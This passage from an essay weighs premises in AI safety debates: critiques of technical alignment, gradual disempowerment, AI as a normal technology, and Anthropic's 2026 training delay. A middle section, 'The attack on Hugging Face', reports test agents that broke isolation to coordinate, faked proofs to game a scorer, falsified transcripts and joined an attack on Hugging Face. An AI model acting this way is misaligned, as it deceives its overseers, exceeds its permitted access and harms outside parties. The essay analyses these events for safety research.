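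Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a stronger claim in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They objected that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, and concluded that "only a sociotechnical approach" can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. This is hard to dispute if such an approach includes technical work, but if the claim is that money should move from technical to social research, it needs evidence about what each would achieve, which neither side has.

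People who fear a takeover can reasonably reply that the harm a bail score does depends on the judge, but a system that could overpower humanity would harm people whatever their courts and regulators were like. Good institutions could make it less likely that anyone builds such a system, or connects it to a power grid before testing it, but they would be of little use once it had taken over. So the model's aims matter more here than in the bail case, and it makes more sense to study them separately.

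### Who uses the safety research

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who worries about human extinction, makes a similar argument from inside the safety community. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) argues that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help, so researchers can't choose one to avoid thinking about corporate ethics or geopolitics. A more obedient model is more useful to someone building a dangerous one, and tools for understanding models help developers improve them faster. Alignment also makes AI products better, so it usually brings powerful AI closer.

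The obvious reply is that a technical solution can be necessary without being sufficient. If an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, people need alignment however badly they might use it. But this doesn't show that every advance in alignment helps. Suppose that takeover has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, misuse has a 5% chance. The total risk is 14.5%. A new technique cuts the risk of takeover to 6% but also speeds up a race between companies:

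| Risk of misuse after the technique | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 10.7% |
| 8% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 15.4% |

The same technique can make people much safer, barely safer or less safe, and no laboratory test of the AI model could show which. This is what Critch means by the need for a social model. Critch doesn't say that technical work does harm on average, and the argument doesn't imply it.

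Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, argues that partial success in alignment can be dangerous. Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that hardly does what people want, but a somewhat better aligned one is useful enough to sell and still not trustworthy. A company that could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody would keep the money, while the rest of the world bore almost all of the risk. Each such system would cause about 8,000 deaths on average, and if companies released 100,000 of them, the chance of extinction would be almost 10%.

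### Ill-defined, unsolvable and insufficient

Großmann (2026) combines all of these objections, arguing that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee alignment even to a fixed target, and that even guaranteed alignment wouldn't keep society safe.

On the first claim, Großmann warns against judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its users wished. If transformers caused a disaster decades later, a critic could call the system misaligned in hindsight, and could say the same of a system linked to almost any harm. Großmann therefore wants people to define the target beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

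People's values change, partly because of AI. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may come to want less human company, and then rate the companion more highly. A system that learns what people want can keep up with changing values by measuring them again, but this is harder when the system itself influences how they change. The problem matters less for a target such as "don't deceive your developers", which can stay the same while people's values change.

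The second claim rests partly on undecidability results and is weaker than it sounds, since by "not solvable" Großmann means only that no general guarantee is available. Großmann answers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough by arguing that rare failures add up at scale. A system that fails once in a million tasks and does 100 million tasks a day fails about 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude emails, but not if one of them could start an epidemic. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on what a failure can do, and approximate alignment may still be good enough for a system whose worst failures other safeguards can contain.

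Großmann cites research on predictive policing for the third claim. For example, two districts might each have ten crimes a week, while the police patrol only the district with more crimes on record and record only the crimes they see. If one district starts with 11 crimes on record and the other with 10, the totals after ten weeks are 111 and 10. Every entry is accurate, and the system did what its designers specified.

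Großmann also argues that alignment "does not compose", which contradicts the recombination premise. In one study, agents counted as aligned if they followed their default opinion, but pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. The experiments on teams of agents support the same conclusion. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The studies therefore show that the effects of current training don't reliably carry over to groups, but leave open whether those of better training would.

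The three claims also depend on how broadly alignment is defined. If it means following a user's instructions, it is fairly easy to define but almost obviously insufficient, since a user can ask for something harmful. If it means acting well toward everyone affected, including through other agents, it might be nearly sufficient but is much harder to define and check. Großmann's argument is strongest against anyone who uses the narrow meaning to claim that alignment is nearly solved and the broad one to claim that it will keep society safe.

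### Who is a solutionist?

Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, criticizes the field for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable, neglecting the power of the companies that fund research, and leaving decisions to closed groups of experts. Pi points out that societies have limited research into nuclear weapons and human embryos, so they could at least discuss whether they want AGI.

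The charge is often wrong about what safety researchers believe. MIRI wants governments to halt the work, which would make no sense if it thought AGI was inevitable. Leike, Soares and Fallenstein, and Amodei and colleagues all deny or avoid the technical sufficiency premise. Researchers can work on one part of a problem without thinking the other parts are unimportant. The charge is more accurate when a company presents its safety research as a sufficient reason to go ahead.

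Selbst and colleagues borrow a more useful version from the STS scholars Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Debate about a technology often ends in *rhetorical closure*, when the groups that matter describe the problem as solved. Sometimes they do this by redefining the problem to fit a solution they already have, as a company could by defining alignment as a good score on its own audit. The checking premise then fails for a social reason, which readers can look for. This hasn't happened everywhere. Anthropic's researchers have continued to publish doubts about how far their training generalises, even after near-perfect scores on particular tests.

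### The critics' own assumptions

The critics' remedies depend on solvability premises too. Großmann cites results from *social choice theory*, the mathematics of combining people's preferences, to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. The same kind of difficulty arises in a citizens' assembly. Suppose three equal groups rank possible rules for medical chatbots:

- The first prefers strict rules, then moderate, then loose.
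- The second prefers moderate, then loose, then strict.
- The third prefers loose, then strict, then moderate.

Two-thirds of the assembly prefer strict rules to moderate ones, two-thirds prefer moderate to loose, and two-thirds prefer loose to strict. Whichever rules the assembly chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer another option.

Real assemblies cope by compromising and voting again later. But a critic who accepts an imperfect vote should also consider whether a model could be aligned well enough with a contested target. It is also hard to check whether participation is fair. Pi praises the 2025 Paris AI summit for gathering more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, then notes that they mainly reflected European and American views. The number of contributions is a poor test of fairness, just as an audit score is a poor test of whether a model is safe. Dobbe and colleagues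 also admit that refusing bad systems may not, by itself, lead to a more just society.

Großmann's remedy is *resilience*, in which developers and institutions monitor how AI affects society and adapt quickly when harm appears. This assumes that they can notice the harm in time to act, although Großmann argues in the same paper that monitors can't reliably detect harm and that its causes are hard to foresee. If institutions take six months to respond to a harmful use of AI, the use grows by about 40% in that time if it doubles every year, and 64-fold if it doubles every month. Resilience against a takeover also requires that people survive the first failure with enough power to respond.

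Großmann applies a double standard, asking whether anyone can guarantee alignment in general but asking only that society become more resilient. If alignment research is also judged by whether it is improving, it is doing reasonably well.

LaCroix is more consistent, claiming that institutions can manage misalignment, not that they can end it. This claim still needs a weak existence premise, that some arrangement would keep misalignment tolerable. LaCroix's own three axes apply to regulators, who act on behalf of voters, rely on imperfect measures and know less than the companies they oversee. LaCroix lists audits, incident reports and liability rules among the possible remedies, and grants that even a fair procedure leaves flawed objectives and hidden information in place. The paper doesn't test these remedies or explain how auditors would judge a system much more capable than they are.

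Investigations like the NTSB's are probably the best evidence for the critics' approach. NTSB investigators found causes that inspecting the software alone would have missed, and a company can act on such findings before the next crash. But this method relies on studying accidents after they happen, so it works best where some accidents are tolerable.

### Where the two sides agree

Few people on either side now defend a purely technical or purely social approach. Großmann wants technical alignment to complement political measures, and LaCroix describes the structural account as an addition to technical work. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) points out that the US standards agency NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature", and that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used similar language when it was founded. The institute's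 safety case for debate includes three claims about the model and one about the setting in which it is deployed.

The two groups have also worked together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) finds considerable overlap in the outcomes the two groups want, while acknowledging that they have clashed over priorities in the past. Its co-authors include technical researchers such as Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger and Julian Michael.

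The critics and technical safety researchers still disagree about how likely a takeover is, and so about how much effort should go into preventing one. But some of the most worried technical researchers share the critics' doubts about whether anyone should be building these systems. Krueger told other safety researchers that the AI ethics community had expertise they lacked and hardly understood, and that people may have to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time". Pi, who accuses the field of taking AGI for granted, wants the public to discuss that possibility.

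## Removing the assumptions and seeing which conclusions remain

Krueger and Pi are on opposite sides of the debate, but both think people should consider doing without AGI. People can reach the same conclusion from different premises, so a conclusion may still hold if one of its premises is false. We can test each conclusion by supposing that its premises are false, one at a time, and checking whether it still follows.

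In the table below, "stands" means the argument doesn't need the premise, and "weakens" means only a narrower or less certain version remains. "Falls" means the argument no longer supports the conclusion, which could still be true for another reason. The problem to solve is making AI more capable in the two rows about growth, keeping AI's harms tolerable in the last row, and alignment in the others.

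| Conclusion | Without existence | Without division | Without checking | Without recombination | Without technical sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can act against their developers' intentions | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Solving alignment makes advanced AI safe | Weakens | Stands | Weakens | Weakens | Falls |
| Automated alignment research will keep pace | Falls | Weakens | Falls | Falls | Stands |
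| AI progress will accelerate sharply | Falls | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Stands |
| Growth will run to a mathematical singularity | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| Development should halt until alignment is solved | Falls | Stands | Falls | Stands | Weakens |
| Development should halt until it meets a stated risk standard | Stands | Stands | Weakens | Weakens | Stands |
| People could lose their influence without an AI takeover | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
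| Resilience can keep AI's harms tolerable | Falls | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Stands |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face.

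Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the proof, so they tried to fool the scorer or alter the record. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

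OpenAI didn't intend any of this, and agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. One case is enough to show that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions. This conclusion depends on none of the five premises, so people who think alignment is easy and people who think it is impossible both have to accept it. It does assume that someone can recognise such an act afterwards, but that is a much weaker assumption than that someone can certify a model in advance.

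Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. These limits make the counts and the account of motives less certain, but they hardly affect the main fact.

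Stronger conclusions need more premises. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is different from seeking power. Most of those that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI might have prevented the attack by removing the broken tasks, but the task writers didn't know which ones were broken, and developers who set thousands of tasks will probably always include a few.

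### What solving alignment would settle

The conclusion that solving alignment makes advanced AI safe does not hold without the assumption of technical sufficiency, since an aligned system can still serve a bad purpose. For example, Chan and colleagues describe how a state with a modest lead in military research could use rapidly improving AI to turn that lead into a decisive advantage, and how its rivals might attack first to prevent this. This could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its operators asked.

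A narrower conclusion survives: solving alignment would remove the danger of AI pursuing aims its developers never chose. That would be a major benefit, and it would cover what happened at Hugging Face. The other premises affect how useful this conclusion is. If alignment has no solution, the conclusion may be true but has no practical use, because its condition can never be met. If people can't recognise a solution, they won't know when they are safe. And if recombination fails, a company could align each agent and still have an unsafe team of agents.

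Even if automation works well, alignment research may not keep pace with capability research, because it may speed up less. Suppose AI makes capability research and 60% of alignment research ten times as fast, but the other 40% of alignment research depends on human judgment and goes no faster. By Amdahl's law, alignment research as a whole would then be only about 2.2 times as fast (1 / (0.4 + 0.06)).

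The gap exists because computers can score more of capability research, so the checking premise holds for more of it. Chan and colleagues add that people may lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they do less of the research themselves. The 40% that people judge could then take longer than it does today.

Speed doesn't help if no solution exists, and if separate findings can't be combined, a company could have thousands of sound ones and still not know whether its next model is safe. The argument is weakened less if the work can't be divided among many copies, because a single AI researcher that thinks faster than a person would still be useful. If the only premise that holds is that results can be checked on narrow tasks, the remaining conclusion is that AI can speed up the parts of alignment research whose success a trusted measure can score. Anthropic's experiments with automated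 researchers support roughly this conclusion.

### Acceleration and the singularity

Chan and colleagues support the case for a sharp acceleration by asking readers to imagine the reverse. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically. This is good evidence that researchers matter, but weak evidence about what adding more would do. A restaurant with ten cooks would struggle if nine left, but ninety more cooks in the same kitchen wouldn't make ten times as many dinners.

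Chan and colleagues expect that once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If the work can't be divided among more researchers, any acceleration will have to come from AI that thinks faster or better.

Without the checking premise, acceleration is still plausible in code and mathematics, where computers can check whether a change is an improvement. Without the recombination premise, advances in software might not help with chips or the rest of the economy, though software could keep improving itself. The existence premise here is that much better methods remain to be found. Few people doubt that some remain, but nobody knows how many.

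The conclusion that AI progress could accelerate sharply still holds under most of these changes, and it is enough to justify some policies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their software is improving. Those figures would be useful even if progress didn't accelerate, because they would show that it hadn't.

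The argument for a mathematical singularity assumes that there are endless improvements and that researchers can find, recognise and combine them without limit. It fails even if we grant all five premises, because each round of improvement takes some time. Almost no practical recommendation depends on the argument, so refuting it barely weakens the case for preparing for a rapid takeoff.

### Halting without a final solution

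MIRI's proposed halt until alignment is solved becomes a permanent ban if no solution exists. Such a ban could still be right, because if superintelligence can't be aligned, that is a strong reason never to build it. But its supporters would have to defend giving up the benefits permanently rather than for a few decades. The proposal also assumes, to a small extent, that a technical solution is enough, because resuming as soon as alignment is solved presumes that misuse and conflict won't be just as dangerous.

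A halt that lasts until developers meet a stated risk standard doesn't need a permanent solution. For example, governments might forbid anyone to train a more capable model until independent assessors put its chance of causing a catastrophe below one in 10,000. Developers could meet this standard with better alignment, stronger containment, better institutions, or some combination. If they never met it, the halt would continue for the same reason it was imposed. Governments could also impose it again if later models turned out to be more dangerous.

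Others have proposed something similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-developed amplification and debate, now expects a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. To apply such a rule, governments would still have to define "much better" or "high confidence".

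Assessors can't measure a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe by counting catastrophes. Even for an ordinary failure, they would need about 30,000 trials without one to be 95% confident that its chance is below one in 10,000. A practical standard would therefore rely on things people can test, such as whether professional hackers can steal the model, or whether the model does worse on safety tasks than on matched tasks unrelated to safety. But passing each test separately doesn't show that the total risk is below the limit, so this version relies on checking and, to some extent, on recombination.

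With tests this imperfect, assessors will often disagree, and the result may depend mainly on the rule for handling disagreement. If the halt continues when assessors disagree, developers have to show that their model is safe, but if it ends, critics have to show that the model is dangerous. Two governments could adopt the same numerical standard and get opposite results because they chose different rules.

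In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes it is "possible to build AI safely". This last belief is the existence premise. Amodei says that Anthropic's plans depend on it and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

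In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei has to believe more than this, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable. Lifland also believes safe AI is possible, but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long a solution will take.

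In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Having the option to slow down is useful whichever of the five premises are true, provided that it doesn't cost too much and nobody abuses it. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

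### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
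3. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one makes the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could become unable to influence events, or even to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers. Governments tax workers, need them to run public services, and rely on soldiers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments that no longer depend on people in these ways to states funded by oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens.

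People might not notice the loss at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income, and then the economy grows a hundredfold while their income only doubles. Their share falls to 2%. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but if the price of land has also risen a hundredfold, they can afford only a fiftieth as much land as before.

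Step 5 is where the argument differs most from other accounts of AI risk. A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. That would fix the economic problem, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They deny recombination, since a remedy for the economic problem can make the political one worse. They also deny technical sufficiency, saying that it isn't enough to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions. The argument therefore stands in every column of the table.

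The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose assume that the problem can be solved. They believe people can still intervene, but say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They suggest measuring human influence, for instance by the share of major company decisions that AI makes, but admit that many systems have no outside standard to measure against. Their argument that the danger exists therefore assumes less than their argument that people can avoid it.

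The argument also relies on step 1. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that this step assumes societies are aligned well enough to correct themselves, and that misjudging how well aligned they are would affect the rest of the argument. If many people have little influence now, they have less to lose, but they also have fewer ways to resist.

### Would people who own the machines be safe?

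In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to the objection that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits and should become richer and more powerful than ever. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings also went from absolute power to a largely ceremonial role.

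The example of the kings is weaker than it looks, because they didn't lose power unnoticed while everyone followed the rules. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled the country after an invasion. Duvenaud concedes that there is no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live forever on a small share of the income machines generate. The claim that people would be in a vulnerable position is easier to defend than his estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

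*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, judges gradual disempowerment about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. It also gives alignment a larger role than Kulveit and colleagues do, because an AI adviser that serves its owner's long-term interests might warn the owner before it was too late.

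*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) reaches a similar point from a more pessimistic direction. It treats the relationship as a bargain in which institutions can protect people only while what AI would lose without human help, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is greater than the share of resources people need. If AI would lose 10% of its output without human help and another 5% in a conflict, while people need 8% of the total, people are safe because 15 is more than 8. Once AI no longer needs human help, it would lose only the 5%, so taking the 8% becomes worthwhile.

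The paper considers the reply that laws would protect people anyway. Enforcing those laws will require either another AI that cares about people or a limit built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. If this is right, the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is independent of alignment only if alignment means, narrowly, that AI does what its owners want. An AI that cared about everybody might prevent the outcome, though it would have to act against the wishes of some of the companies and governments that use it.

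Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also organise and resist, and they act on what they expect to happen. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and voters who expect to lose their power may act long before they lose it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society.

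Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does address it, arguing that states with AI police could predict and suppress protests and that competition would punish countries that held back. So the two sides disagree about whether resistance would work. Jedlička's version isn't entirely reassuring, because a major social conflict over AI could do great harm even if it kept people in charge.

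Some early evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied how individuals use AI assistants and looked for situations in which this use disempowers them. It distinguishes these situations from the permanent, structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also points out that deferring to an assistant isn't always a problem, since a patient who follows good medical advice may gain control over their life. The study predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone, which could make the early stages of disempowerment hard to recognise.

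### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also start from institutions but reach a much calmer conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A new AI method has little effect until people build products with it, and the products have little effect until people reorganise their work around them.
2. Those later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods.
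3. Slow adoption gives people time to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.
4. The main risks are therefore accidents, misuse and social harms such as inequality, while a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI remains speculative.
5. Since nobody can be sure of this, governments should invest in resilience, which helps in many possible futures, and avoid drastic measures that concentrate power over AI.

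Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption of technical sufficiency. A model has no information about whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or for fraud, so aligning the model more carefully won't stop the fraud. Email filters and alert bank staff are more likely to stop it.

Arguments for relying on society's defences still assume that a solution exists, but only in the weak sense that some combination of defences will keep the harm tolerable. They assume that the problem can be divided, with one set of institutions handling cybersecurity and another handling public health, and that these separate defences will add up. This conflicts directly with Kulveit and colleagues' view that protecting one part of society can weaken another. The arguments also assume that people will notice most problems in time, though some defences, such as backups, work against problems nobody has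 foreseen.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Lifland and other forecasters who take rapid progress towards superintelligence seriously. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. Much of their disagreement is about whether and when that will happen, which makes it easier to test.

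Evidence from 2026 counts against step 2 in one important industry, AI development. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. AI companies can use a new model in their own research before hospitals or factories adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't guarantee slow progress in AI.

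But Chan and colleagues also accept much of the argument about the wider world. They say even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because scientists would still have to run experiments, companies would have to build supply chains, and both would have to comply with regulations. So AI could become far more capable within a few years while most of the economy changed slowly.

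Resilience will also work better against some threats than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI as quickly as attackers can. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Resilience against a pandemic therefore has to be in place before the threat appears.

The attack on Hugging Face gives both sides some support. An ordinary safeguard, keeping the agents apart, failed before the internal model among them had reached any customer. But Narayanan and Kapoor's approach worked, only after the attack had happened. The attack ended, outside researchers investigated it, and nobody permanently lost control of the agents.

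### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

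Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime and Anthropic can use what it learns when training starts. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both descriptions can be accurate, since six weeks could halve a three-month lead for Anthropic even if each week of delay gives the world about ten more hours before dangerous capabilities arrive.

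The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time. Suppose the next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and six weeks of work reduce this to 0.9%. Suppose also that society's general preparations reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point a year. Two and a half extra days of preparation then reduce the risk by about 0.007 points, while the work on the model reduces it by 0.1 points, about fifteen times as much.

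The larger benefit depends on the existence premise, because Anthropic has to find improvements that work. It also depends on whether the work can be divided among researchers. If alignment needs fifteen years of sequential steps, six weeks is less than 1% of that time. But a commenter under StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If the work divides well, a hundred extra researchers could do in six weeks what would take one researcher more than eleven years.

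Anthropic says it required a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. If people can check whether a model or company meets that standard, waiting to meet it is a small version of a halt that lasts until developers meet a risk standard. Security is easier to check than alignment, since Anthropic can hire people to try to steal the weights. An alignment improvement that only looks real could be worse than none, because the company might relax other safeguards.

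Better security is useful even if the alignment work achieves nothing, so that part of the benefit hardly depends on recombination. The alignment work does depend on it, because researchers will develop their methods on existing models, and those methods will have to work together on a more capable model and then on teams of its copies.

Without the assumption of technical sufficiency, the delay does little to reduce the risks from other developers. Even if Anthropic's next model were perfectly safe, a rival could use the six weeks to catch up with a less careful one. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards legislation that would apply to every leading developer, and the delay would be much more useful if it helped to bring about that legislation. Before the delay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had questioned whether the industry should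 police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei's concern is sincere, because a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future AI more capable. This wait may matter more than the training delay because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that continuing it throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay it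 by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the company's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver should stop. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 90 to 85 shortens it by about 11%, and slowing to 50 shortens it by about 70%. Either reduction helps only if the driver can see the edge from beyond the car's stopping distance.
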